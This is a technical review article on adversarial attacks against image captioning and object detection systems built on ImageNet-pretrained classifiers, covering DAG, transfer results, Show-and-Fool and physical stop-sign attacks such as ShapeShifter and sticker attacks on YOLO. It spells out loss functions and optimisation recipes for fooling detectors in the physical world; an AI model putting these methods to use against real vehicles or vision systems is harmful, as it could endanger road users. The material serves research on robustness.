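# Adversarial attacks on captioning and detection systems built on ImageNet-pretrained classifiers

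## Before 2017: image classifiers as parts of other systems

Adversarial attacks on captioning and detection systems are small, deliberate changes to a picture that make the system describe it wrongly or find the wrong objects in it. An image captioner writes a sentence describing a picture, an object detector draws a box around each object and names it, and a visual question answering model answers a question about a picture. Builders of these systems often start with a network already trained to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and train a new part on top of it. Since many of these classifiers are free to download, an attacker can study one and may learn how to fool a private captioner or detector. Whether that works depends a good deal on how the builder joined the two parts.

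### Cutting a classifier before its last layer

An ImageNet classifier is a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the output of the layer below. The last layer turns a few thousand of these numbers into one score per category, and the category with the highest score becomes the label. If an engineer removes that layer, the remaining network still outputs numbers that summarize the picture. These numbers are called features, and the remaining network is called a feature extractor or, in work on detection, a backbone. The engineer then trains a new part on top, called the head, which may be a caption decoder, a box predictor, or a classifier over possible answers.

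The whole system is h(f(x)), where x is the image, f is the extractor and h is the head. *Mimic and Fool* (Chaturvedi and Garain, 2019) treats f as a function from an m × n × 3 array of pixel values (height, width and three colours) to a list of d numbers. In the original classifier, h is only the last layer, but a captioner can use the same f with a far more complicated h.

Captioning and detection systems reused ImageNet classifiers mainly because labelled data for their own tasks was scarce. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016), in *Show and Tell*, note that the good captioning datasets of the time held fewer than 100,000 images, about a tenth of what ImageNet offered, and that starting from ImageNet weights helped their captioner a lot on new images. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, made the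 same case for detection. Their detector, R-CNN, reached a mean average precision (mAP, the usual accuracy score for detectors) of 53.3% on the Pascal VOC 2012 benchmark, a relative improvement of more than 30% over the previous best. The improvement came from both pretraining and running the network on candidate regions of the image.

In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) reused OverFeat, a public classifier trained on the 1.2 million photographs and 1000 categories of the 2013 ImageNet contest, without retraining it. They fed the 4096 outputs of its first fully connected layer to a linear support vector machine, a very simple classifier. On the Pascal VOC 2007 photographs, which contain 20 kinds of object, this scored 73.9 points of average precision, against 71.1 for the strongest of three rivals. This is perhaps unsurprising because, as they acknowledge,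 ImageNet covers nearly all the Pascal categories. Flowers were a harder test. The plain features gave 74.7% accuracy on 102 categories, below the 80.7% of the best older method, and accuracy reached 86.8% only after the team added cropped and rotated training pictures and rescaled the features. They also tested every layer on Pascal VOC and found that accuracy rose with depth except at the last two fully connected layers, which supports taking features from slightly before the end of the network.

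The builder must then decide whether to freeze the extractor, which keeps its pretrained weights unchanged, or fine-tune it, which trains them further on the new task. Fine-tuning tends to improve accuracy: Razavian and colleagues quote Girshick's detector at 46.2 mAP on Pascal VOC 2007 with off-the-shelf features and 53.1 after fine-tuning. It also needs data, and Chaturvedi and Garain observe that builders usually attempt it only when they have plenty. The choice matters to an attacker because a frozen extractor inside a private product has the same weights as the network that anyone can download.

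### Three designs

Show and Tell, the captioner of Vinyals and colleagues, passes the picture through the extractor once and takes the last hidden layer as a single vector. The head is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that carries a memory from each word to the next. It receives the image vector one step before the first word and never again. From then on its input is the preceding word, and its output is a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Training maximises the probability of the human caption, which factors word by word:

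log p(S | x) = Σₜ log p(Sₜ | x, S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁)

Vinyals and colleagues tried feeding the image in at every step, but the results got worse because the network could exploit noise in the image and overfitted more easily. They therefore fed it in only once, so all the information the caption generator gets about the image passes through one vector. The original system used the GoogLeNet classifier and later a batch-normalised successor. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) targets the public TensorFlow version, which uses the newer Inception-v3, whose vector has 2048 numbers.

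Vinyals and colleagues at first trained Show and Tell with the extractor frozen, because changing it did harm. For a captioning competition in 2015, they trained the LSTM alone for about 500,000 steps and then trained both parts together for another 100,000. When they trained both from the start, noisy early gradients from the LSTM corrupted the extractor, which never recovered. Fine-tuning raised BLEU-4, a score for the overlap between two sentences, by one point. The captions also began to name colours correctly, as in "a blue and yellow train". Vinyals and colleagues think it plausible that the top layers of an ImageNet classifier discard colour because it helps little in telling the categories apart. If so, a fine-tuned extractor keeps different properties of the picture than the original does, and an attacker who studies only the original cannot see that difference.

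Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, cut lower down. They used VGG, another ImageNet classifier, without fine-tuning, and stopped at a convolutional layer whose output still has a spatial layout: a 14 × 14 grid with 512 numbers in each cell. The caption decoder treats this as 196 vectors a₁ to a₁₉₆, one per patch of the picture, though the patches overlap heavily. Before each word, a small network computes a relevance score eᵢ for every patch from aᵢ and the decoder's current state. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the decoder receives the weighted average:

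αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ),  z = Σᵢ αᵢ aᵢ

The weights αᵢ form an attention map that changes from word to word. Xu and colleagues also trained a "hard" variant that samples one patch instead of averaging. Their paper describes the 19-layer VGG, but the version that Chaturvedi and Garain later attacked uses a fine-tuned 16-layer VGG16 as its extractor, with the same 14 × 14 × 512 feature map.

Detection needs the spatial layout even more. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) uses one feature map both to find candidate regions and to classify the objects in them. A small network slides over the map and considers nine reference boxes, in three sizes and three shapes, at each position. It scores each box for whether it contains any object and adjusts the box's edges. A 1000 × 600 picture yields roughly 20,000 boxes. The system removes near-duplicates and keeps at most 300 boxes as region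 proposals. Another part of the head then uses the same map inside each proposal to classify the object and refine the box.

Ren and colleagues also started from ImageNet weights. With VGG-16, they trained the layers from the third block upwards and kept the four lowest convolutional layers fixed, mainly to save memory. They needed four rounds of training to make the part that proposes regions and the part that labels them use the same feature map, because training each part separately changes the shared layers in different ways. Sharing the map raised mAP on Pascal VOC 2007 from 68.5 to 69.9, and computing the proposals took almost no extra computation. It also means that a disturbance of the map reaches both the proposals and the labels.

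"The same extractor" therefore means different things across these designs. Xu and colleagues kept every pretrained weight, Ren and colleagues kept those in the lower layers, and Vinyals and colleagues eventually used the pretrained weights only as a starting point for further training.

### Perturbations, budgets and gradients

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change r, in Euclidean length, that makes a classifier assign x + r to a label chosen in advance, while keeping all pixel values in the valid range. They altered pictures that AlexNet, a 2012 ImageNet classifier, had classified correctly so that it labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two levels out of 255. In an early attack on a reused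 feature extractor, they also trained a car recogniser on the frozen features of a network that had learned from unlabelled YouTube images, and found faint perturbations that made the recogniser miss cars. Because they attacked the assembled system, the experiment doesn't show whether a perturbation made for one head would also fool another.

Attackers usually set a perturbation budget, the largest change to the image that they allow, and two norms are common for measuring it. The l∞ norm of a perturbation δ, max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single pixel value, so under a budget of 16 no value can change by more than 16 of 255 levels. The l2 norm, √(Σ δᵢ²), is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Unlike an l∞ budget, an l2 budget can allow large changes to a few values when it allows only small changes to all of them. For example, a 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 values,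 and changing every one by 16 levels gives an l2 norm of about 24.3 when values run from 0 to 1. With the same l2 budget, an attacker could instead change about 590 values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest unchanged.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions: many tiny changes, each in the harmful direction, add up. This led them to a fast attack that takes a single step. The iterative gradient attack repeats smaller steps of the same kind:

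xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L( h(f(xₜ)), y ) ) )

L is the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the label y. Its gradient gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves up or down by the step size α. Clipping then brings each value back within the budget around its original value and within the valid range. With the correct label as y, the attack is untargeted and accepts any wrong output. For a targeted attack, which seeks a chosen wrong output, the attacker sets y to that output and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Chen and colleagues set no fixed budget. They minimise c · loss + ‖δ‖₂², where δ is the change to the picture, and search for a suitable constant c. A larger c makes the attack more likely to succeed and the change more visible.

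By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is Jᵀg, where g contains the derivatives of the loss with respect to the features and J contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. The head determines g, the direction in which an attack should move the features, and multiplying by Jᵀ converts this into pixel changes. Two systems with the same extractor have the same J at the same image and differ only in g. If their heads produce similar g, a perturbation computed for one system will tend to work on the other.

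An attacker can also craft the perturbation without using the head. *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, by Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), is about changing an image's internal representation, and *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) gives a general method. The attacker chooses a layer and a target t, such as the features of another picture, then takes repeated gradient steps on the image to shrink the Euclidean distance between f(x + δ) and t. This requires no label or knowledge of h.

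### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including its weights, and can compute the gradient above directly. A black-box attacker knows none of it. A grey-box attacker knows part of it, which here nearly always means the extractor but not the head. An attacker without the full system computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a model they can access, and relies on transfer, the tendency of an image made on one model to fool another. Transfer to a model that does a different task is called cross-task transfer. Chaturvedi and Garain point out that only a limited number of extractors are in common use, so an attacker targeting a system with a frozen extractor could prepare an image for each.

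Adversarial images can transfer between networks that share no weights, but the effect is weaker. Szegedy and colleagues measured this between small networks trained separately to read handwritten digits. Images made on a network with two layers of 200 units fooled a similar network with layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, and images made on the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Stronger random noise fooled neither. These conditions should favour transfer, since the two networks had nearly the same design and did the same task.

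Researchers can easily measure the success of an attack on a classifier by counting the images whose label changes, or changes to the chosen one. Captions are harder to score because, as Chen and colleagues note, treating each sentence as its own class would give an enormous number of classes, many with the same meaning. Researchers therefore count exact matches with a target caption and use an overlap score such as BLEU or METEOR to show how close the other captions came. For an untargeted attack, a fall in BLEU is weaker evidence of success, since two correct captions can share few words. In the 2015 competition, human captions ranked 13th of 16 entries by BLEU-4 but third by METEOR. For detectors, researchers measure the drop in mAP, a single number that reflects missed objects, false detections, wrong labels and badly placed boxes.

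### Two heads on one extractor

A toy example with two features illustrates the carry-over problem. Feature a is high for dogs, feature b is high for cats, and a picture of a dog has a = 2 and b = 1. The classifier outputs "cat" when b exceeds a, but the caption head writes "cat" only when b exceeds twice a.

| Features (a, b) | Classifier | Caption head |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the clean picture | dog | dog |
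| (1.4, 1.6) | cat | dog |
| (0.8, 1.9) | cat | cat |
| (0.5, 2.5), copied from a cat picture | cat | cat |

An attacker who targets the classifier and stops at the first success may well end at (1.4, 1.6), where the captioner still describes a dog. Continuing to (0.8, 1.9) fools both. The shortest distance across the classifier's boundary is about 0.71 in feature space, compared with about 1.34 for the caption head, so the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier is too small to fool the caption head. Perturbations can transfer because both heads use the features that the attacker has changed, but a shared extractor does not guarantee transfer. Chen and colleagues later measured how often perturbations made on the classifier alone change a caption.

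Copying all the features is more reliable. At (0.5, 2.5), any head must give the same output as it gives for the real cat picture, because its input is identical. This still doesn't guarantee an error. A head that used only the sum a + b would get 3 for the clean dog, the cat and the attacked picture, so the attack would not change its output.

All of this assumes that the attacker has the right f. If the builder fine-tuned the extractor after downloading it, the picture that produces (0.5, 2.5) with the public weights might produce (1.1, 1.9) in the finished captioner. Because 1.9 is less than twice 1.1, the caption would be about a dog again.

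## 2017 and 2018: the first attacks on object detectors

An object detector is harder to fool than a classifier because it classifies the same object many times. Faster R-CNN places many overlapping proposals on a dog, and it still finds the dog if even one of them keeps the label "dog". *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which attacks all the proposals at once. DAG also works on semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image, where it targets the labels of pixels instead of proposals.

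### Dense Adversary Generation

DAG is a white-box attack. The attacker first runs the detector on the clean picture and chooses which proposals to attack. A proposal qualifies if its overlap with a real object and the detector's confidence in that object's class both exceed the low threshold of 0.1. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

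Each chosen proposal tₙ has a correct label lₙ, and the attacker gives it a wrong one, l′ₙ. The wrong labels come from a random shuffle of the list of classes, made once per picture, in which no class keeps its own place. All the dogs in one picture might become trains, for example. If s(x, t, k) is the score that the detector gives class k in proposal t, before the softmax, the loss is:

L(x) = Σₙ [ s(x, tₙ, lₙ) − s(x, tₙ, l′ₙ) ]

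Lowering this loss pushes the correct scores down and the wrong ones up. At each step the sum includes only the proposals that the detector still labels correctly, so the work shrinks as the attack proceeds. The attacker computes r, the negative gradient of that sum with respect to the pixels, rescales it and adds it to the picture:

r′ = 0.5 · r / max |rᵢ|

Each step changes a pixel value by at most 0.5 on the 0-to-255 scale. Unlike the sign step in the iterative gradient attack, this step keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries, so most values change by less than that.

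The attack stops when no chosen proposal has its correct label, or after 150 steps (200 for segmentation). It failed to converge on fewer than 1% of pictures. It took about 47 steps on average against a Faster R-CNN built on ZFNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and about 41 against one built on VGG16. DAG is in effect an untargeted attack, because it drops a proposal from the sum as soon as its label is wrong, even if that label isn't the assigned one. It has no fixed perturbation budget, but across the detectors the root-mean-square colour change per pixel was only 0.0015 to 0.0027 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than one level out of 255.

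The detector computes new proposals for the altered picture, so an attack could fool every original proposal and still fail if the detector labels the new ones correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore made Faster R-CNN remove fewer near-duplicate boxes, by raising the IoU threshold for removal from 0.70 to 0.90. This left about 3000 proposals per picture instead of about 300, so most boxes that the detector might later propose were within a few pixels of one that the attack had covered. The mAP after the attack fell as the threshold rose.

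On the 4952 test images of Pascal VOC 2007, DAG cut the mAP of the VGG16 detector from 69.14 to 5.92 and that of the ZFNet detector from 58.70 to 3.61. Versions of the two detectors trained on additional images from 2012 were more accurate before the attack but fell further, to 3.36 and 1.95. Xie and colleagues also shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, which keeps the amount of change but destroys the pattern. The shuffled versions lowered mAP by less than half a point, so the damage came from the pattern.

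### Transfer between detectors and segmenters

Xie and colleagues next added the perturbations made on one network to the pictures given to another. Besides Faster R-CNN, they used R-FCN, a detector built on the deeper ResNet classifiers, and FCN, a segmentation network. The table gives mAP for the detectors and mean IoU, the usual accuracy score in segmentation, for FCN. A network's score on clean pictures differs between some rows because the tests between detection and segmentation networks used a separate set of 687 pictures.

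| What differs | Perturbation made on | Tested on | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Faster R-CNN, ZFNet, 2007 data | Same design, 2007 and 2012 data | 61.07 | 22.15 |
| Training data | Faster R-CNN, ZFNet, 2007 and 2012 data | Same design, 2007 data | 58.70 | 13.14 |
| Training data | Faster R-CNN, VGG16, 2007 data | Same design, 2007 and 2012 data | 72.07 | 48.05 |
| Training data | Faster R-CNN, VGG16, 2007 and 2012 data | Same design, 2007 data | 69.14 | 31.84 |
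| Extractor | Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | 69.14 | 66.01 |
| Extractor | Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | 58.70 | 56.41 |
| Extractor and detector | Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 78.06 | 74.79 |
| Task | Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | FCN, VGG16 | 54.87 | 43.06 |
| Task | FCN, VGG16 | Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | 68.88 | 56.33 |
| Task and extractor | Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | FCN, VGG16 | 54.87 | 51.94 |
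| Task and extractor | FCN, AlexNet | Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | 68.88 | 68.62 |

When only the training data differed, the attacked detector lost between 24 and 46 points. In these four rows the larger training set contains the smaller one, which might exaggerate the effect, so Xie and colleagues also tested two ZFNet detectors with no training images in common. Perturbations made for each detector still lowered the other's mAP, from 56.03 to 25.40 in one case and from 58.70 to 30.41 in the other. When the extractor differed, the loss was only two or three points.

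Adding perturbations together strengthened black-box attacks, in which the attacker doesn't know the target network. The sum of one perturbation made on a ZFNet detector and one made on a VGG16 detector lowered the accuracy of R-FCN with ResNet-101 from 78.06 to 67.25, while the better of the two alone lowered it to 72.78. The detector still kept most of its accuracy. Xie and colleagues explain the improvement by arguing that perturbations from different architectures point in roughly perpendicular directions and so barely interfere with each other.

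### How much the shared extractor explains

Xie and colleagues conclude that adversarial perturbations are closely related to a network's architecture. Their experiments provide only indirect evidence about attacks on classifiers, because they made every perturbation on a finished detector or segmenter, not on the underlying ImageNet classifier. Their pairs of networks with the same architecture also had other things in common. Two ZFNet detectors have the same kind of head, do the same task, and probably started from the same ImageNet weights, as is normal for Faster R-CNN. If the VGG16 detectors followed the original recipe of Ren and colleagues, their four lowest convolutional layers are identical. The experiments can't separate the effects of shared architecture and shared weights, because they include no pair known to have the same architecture but different starting weights.

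One comparison in segmentation comes closer to isolating the effect of the extractor. Perturbations made on the VGG16 version of FCN lowered DeepLab from 70.72 to 45.16 when DeepLab also used VGG16, but only from 76.11 to 73.98 when it used ResNet-101. The source, the task and DeepLab's training set were the same in both cases. Perturbations from the AlexNet version of FCN lowered the VGG16 version of DeepLab by only about half a point, so general fragility doesn't explain its larger drop. Perturbations transferred between detection and segmentation also lowered scores by about 12 points when both networks used VGG16. In these experiments, having the same extractor mattered more than having the same task, whether because of its design, its starting weights or both.

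Attacks did not always transfer between detectors with the same backbone. Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, ran DAG on a VGG16 Faster R-CNN and tested the resulting images on SSD300, which also uses VGG16 but predicts boxes in a single pass, without region proposals. The attack cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 0.70 to 0.05, but SSD300's only from 0.68 to 0.64. A plausible reason is that DAG computes its gradient through the head of Faster R-CNN and stops as soon as that head fails, like the attacker in the toy example who stops just past the classifier's boundary.

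Wei and colleagues' own attack targets the extractor. They trained a generator, a network that produces the adversarial picture in one pass, on a combination of DAG's loss and a second loss on the feature maps. The second loss pulls the outputs of two middle layers of VGG16 towards fixed random values, with more weight on regions that Faster R-CNN marks as likely to contain an object. With this attack SSD300 fell to 0.20, and Faster R-CNN again fell to 0.05. The generator differs from DAG in more than the added loss, so that loss may not account for the whole difference between the attacks. Still, the results suggest that disturbing the features directly helps an attack work against a second detection head.

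### Stop signs made for classifiers

All these attacks assume that the attacker can edit the pixels that reach the detector. Someone attacking a self-driving car can more easily alter a road sign, which the car's camera captures from changing distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that these changes defeat the attack.

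They made some adversarial stop signs to attack YOLO, a detector that predicts boxes on a fixed grid in a single pass, and others to attack a VGG16 road-sign classifier that they had trained from scratch. They printed the signs on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and ran YOLO on all the photographs. The signs made by an iterative attack on YOLO worked at 0.5 metres, where YOLO found 29% of them and 65% of the clean prints. At 1.5 metres it found 27% and 28%, but this comparison is weak because YOLO missed most of the clean prints too.

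Adversarial signs generated using the classifier also had some effect on YOLO, although the two models shared no weights. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 40% of the signs made with the iterative attack, compared with 67% of their clean versions. At 1.5 metres, it detected 7% of those made with the single-step attack, compared with 30% of their clean versions. However, these figures are based on 30 pictures, and the single-step attack changed pixel values by 51 levels out of 255. Lu and colleagues reported no control with random noise of the same size, so part of the drop may come from the print looking worse.

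Lu and colleagues also printed larger versions of the signs they had altered to fool YOLO, though still smaller than real signs, fixed them to an actual stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and otherwise treated altered and clean prints alike. They argued that a car taking a majority vote over the frames would still stop. But the attacks were weak. They had computed each perturbation for a single view of the sign, and their attack on YOLO pushed the detector's whole output towards zero, including the box coordinates. They acknowledge that much of this effort went into changing irrelevant numbers.

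At about the same time, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues published *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), which describes posters and stickers that make a classifier misread a stop sign from many distances and angles, including from a moving car. Lu's group replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). They ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the photographs and videos of those signs. Both detectors found every altered sign in the published photographs and did about as well on altered signs as on real ones in the videos. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates because they thought the effect was too strong to need statistics.

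Lu and colleagues offered several reasons for the difference. The classifiers received a 32 × 32 crop, apparently cut closely around the sign, which removes most of the variation in size and slant that a moving camera causes. A detector has to find its own boxes, which rarely fit the object exactly, so an adversarial pattern must still work when shifted and rescaled within the box. The detector's input also includes the sign's surroundings and has more pixels. These arguments are sensible, but Lu and colleagues did not test them separately. Their conclusion was also narrower than the title of their first paper. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

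The result is weak evidence about detectors built on the classifier under attack. Both classifiers were road-sign networks, and neither served as the feature extractor of YOLO or Faster R-CNN. One of them, LISA-CNN, is a small network with three convolutional layers trained on American road signs. To fool the detectors, the signs had to work on unrelated networks and in whole scenes instead of cropped pictures, and the test doesn't show which of these changes made them fail. Digital perturbations made on ImageNet classifiers did later lower the accuracy of detectors. Lu's complaint about the choice of victim remains relevant, since *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) still reports its attack on street signs against LISA-CNN.

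### Signs optimised through the detector

Three of the four sceptics soon tried to build such an object. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, took frames from videos of a camera approaching stop signs and searched for one pattern that lowered the highest stop-sign score from Faster R-CNN, averaged over the frames. The patterns almost always worked when pasted digitally into the videos. With one of them, Faster R-CNN found the sign in only 1 of 110 frames. Printed patterns were much less effective. Faster R-CNN found the three printed signs in 65%, 43% and 37% of frames, and an ordinary sign nearby in 58%, 48% and 74%. Only the third pattern, by far the most extreme, had a clear effect, though the true effect may be larger than these figures because the ordinary sign was smaller. Attacks confined to a small area of the sign mostly failed. Lu and colleagues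 suggested that the box prediction step acts as a natural defence. They also claimed to have made the first adversarial examples for detectors, although DAG had already fooled detectors digitally.

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, got much better results from Faster R-CNN with an Inception-v2 extractor. They used a technique called Expectation over Transformation. At every step of the optimisation, they pasted the sign into random background pictures at random positions, sizes and rotations, and lowered the average loss over all of them:

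average over backgrounds and transformations of [ (1/m) Σᵢ L(proposal i, target class) ] + c · ‖sign − original‖²

Here m is the number of region proposals, and a smaller c allows a more visible change. The step that removes near-duplicate proposals has no usable gradient, so they ran it forwards, treated the surviving proposals as fixed and attacked only their labels. They repeated this at every iteration, so the attack followed the proposals as they changed, whereas DAG uses a dense set chosen at the start. They changed only the red area of the sign so that people could still read the white lettering.

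They photographed each printed sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The detector labeled the sign designed to pass for a person as a person in 87% of the photographs, and it mislabeled or missed that sign in 93%. It labeled the sign designed to pass for a sports ball as a sports ball in 40%, and mislabeled or missed it in 93%. Fainter versions were much less effective, and the detector labeled the fainter "person" sign as a person in only 13%.

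The drive-by tests were the most direct response to the sceptics. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues put a real stop sign next to each altered one and drove towards the pair at 5 to 15 miles per hour. In the test of the sign altered to be detected as a person, Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in all 405 frames. It labelled the altered sign a person in 190 frames, detected nothing there in 214, and recognised it as a stop sign in one. This was almost perfect as an untargeted attack, but it produced the target label in slightly less than half of the frames.

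Evtimov's group had meanwhile adapted its own method. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, showed a short video in which stickers hid a stop sign from YOLO v2 until the camera was close, but gave neither rates nor the algorithm. Both followed in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). YOLO v2 divides a picture into 19 × 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each. The attack lowers the highest stop-sign probability in any of these boxes, aiming to bring it below the detection threshold:

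J(x) = max over cells and boxes of P(stop sign)

Two further terms keep the pattern smooth and its colours printable. Eykholt and colleagues' first attempts failed whenever the sign moved to another part of the picture, much as Lu had predicted, so they placed and rotated the sign at random during the optimisation. They then filmed two versions of the attack, a poster covering the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers, starting 30 feet away. They ran Faster R-CNN on the same recordings to measure how well the attacks transferred. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector found no stop sign.

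| Altered sign | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

Together with the drive-by tests, this settled a question that Lu's group had left open, by showing that a printed pattern can fool a detector across many views. YOLO v2 missed the signs in most frames even outdoors, so a majority vote across frames would not have helped. Eykholt and colleagues give no miss rate for an unaltered sign, so some of the misses may be ordinary errors. The sceptics were right that fooling a cropped classifier is much easier. The successful attacks needed access to a detector's gradients, random changes of view during optimisation and plainly visible alterations.

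Neither group attacked a complete driving system. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) later reported that tracking objects from frame to frame makes such attacks harder but doesn't stop carefully made ones. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions whether anyone would bother with such attacks, since an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. This is a strong objection to using the stop sign as an example of a threat, but it doesn't address whether detectors can be fooled.

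The two successful attacks seem to have transferred differently. Indoors, Eykholt's poster worked as well on Faster R-CNN as on YOLO v2, whereas the signs made by Chen, Cornelius and colleagues failed on most of the seven other detectors they tested. One of the seven, an SSD with the same Inception-v2 design as the detector they had attacked, still detected a stop sign in 11, 14 or 15 of the 15 photographs, depending on the sign. A Faster R-CNN with a different extractor, Inception-ResNet-v2, was easier to fool. It detected a stop sign in only one photograph of the "person" sign and in none of the "sports ball" sign. So the pattern in Xie's tables did not hold here, although 15 photographs per sign are few and the two Inception-v2 networks had been trained further inside different detectors.

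Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring. Eykholt's Faster R-CNN output a stop sign only at a confidence of 80% or higher, while the *ShapeShifter* test counted any detection above 30% as a failure of the attack. A sign that lowered the detector's confidence to 50% would succeed in the first test and fail in the second.

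## 2017 and 2018: attacks on image captioning

To change a caption, an attacker has to control a whole sentence in which each word depends on the words before it. Chen and colleagues introduced Show-and-Fool in 2017, a white-box attack on the captioning model Show and Tell that computes gradients through the caption decoder and the feature extractor together. It could make the model write a chosen sentence for almost any photograph. Pictures altered to fool only the ImageNet classifier put the intended object into the caption in about a third of cases at best.

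Chen and colleagues describe their work as the first adversarial attack on image captioning, although at about the same time another team attacked dense captioning, which describes many regions of a picture separately. In 2021, the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* still described attacks on captioning as less popular than attacks on other mainstream vision tasks.

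### How Show-and-Fool chooses a sentence

Show-and-Fool minimises c · loss + ‖δ‖₂², with pixel values that run from −1 to 1. A gradient step could push a value outside that range, so Chen and colleagues optimise a new variable w instead of the pixels:

y = arctanh(x),  x + δ = tanh(w + y)

The original picture corresponds to w = 0. For a pixel value of 0.9, y is about 1.47. Raising w to 1 changes the pixel value to 0.986, and lowering it to −1 changes it to 0.44. Because tanh values are always between −1 and 1, an ordinary optimiser can change w freely without any clipping.

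The loss compares words at each position in the sentence. At position t, the decoder gives every word k in its vocabulary a score zₜ(k), called a logit, which the softmax later turns into a probability. The attacker feeds the decoder the preceding words of the target caption S and measures how far the target word Sₜ trails its strongest rival:

loss = Σₜ max{ −ε, max over k ≠ Sₜ of zₜ(k) − zₜ(Sₜ) }

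Suppose the target begins "A cat", and at the second position "dog" scores 6 and "cat" scores 5. The term for that position is 1, and minimising it raises the score of "cat" and lowers that of "dog". Once "cat" leads by ε, which Chen and colleagues set to 1 in most experiments, the term stays at −1 and has no gradient, so the optimiser works only on positions where the target word does not yet lead by ε.

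If each target word scores highest given the target words before it, a decoder that always picks the top-scoring word will produce the target sentence. A decoder that compares several partial sentences might still produce a different one. Chen and colleagues therefore run the captioner on the altered image and count the attack as successful only when the caption matches the target exactly.

They also tried a simpler loss, the negative log probability of the target sentence, which worked about as well. They recommend the logit version for testing defended captioners, because the gradient of a softmax probability p is p(1 − p), which vanishes when p is close to 0 or 1. This argument is weaker for the log probability, whose gradient, 1 − p, stays close to 1 for an unlikely word unless rounding errors interfere.

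The attack starts with c = 1 and multiplies it by 10 until it succeeds, then tries values in between to find a less visible perturbation. Each value of c takes 1,000 optimisation steps, which take about 38 seconds per picture on one graphics card.

### Keywords in any order

An attacker may only want certain words to appear. For this, Chen and colleagues let each keyword Kⱼ settle wherever it comes closest to winning:

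loss = Σⱼ minₜ max{ −ε, max over k ≠ Kⱼ of zₜ(k) − zₜ(Kⱼ) }

The attack has no target sentence to feed to the decoder, so it starts with the caption of the clean picture. Every five steps, it replaces that caption with the one the model now generates for the altered picture. The keywords gradually appear in the caption.

Two keywords can compete for the same position. Suppose "dog" has the top score at the second word and "cat" trails it by 0.1, while at the fifth word "cat" trails the top score by 3. The smallest term for "cat" is at the second word, so the attack keeps raising the score of "cat" there, where it can only displace "dog". Chen and colleagues add a gate that replaces a position's term with a very large constant if another keyword already has the top score there. The smallest term for "cat" is then at the fifth word, and both keywords can appear in the caption.

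### Results on Show and Tell

Chen and colleagues attacked the public Show and Tell model, which uses Inception-v3, on 1,000 random validation images from MSCOCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. Each target was a caption the model had generated for another random image. This ensured that the model could produce the targets, since a model that has never seen a passive sentence in training may be unable to write one. They took keywords from the same kind of caption, leaving out common words such as "the" and "and".

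| Goal | Success rate | Mean l2 norm of successful perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact caption | 95.8% | 2.213 |
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.589 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.363 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.626 |

These changes are very small. Inception-v3 normally takes 299 × 299 pixel images, so if the norms use the same −1 to 1 scale as the attack, a norm of 2.213 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about half a level on the 0–255 pixel scale. Changes of this order led the model to caption a stop sign as "a brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed" and a cake as "a dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee".

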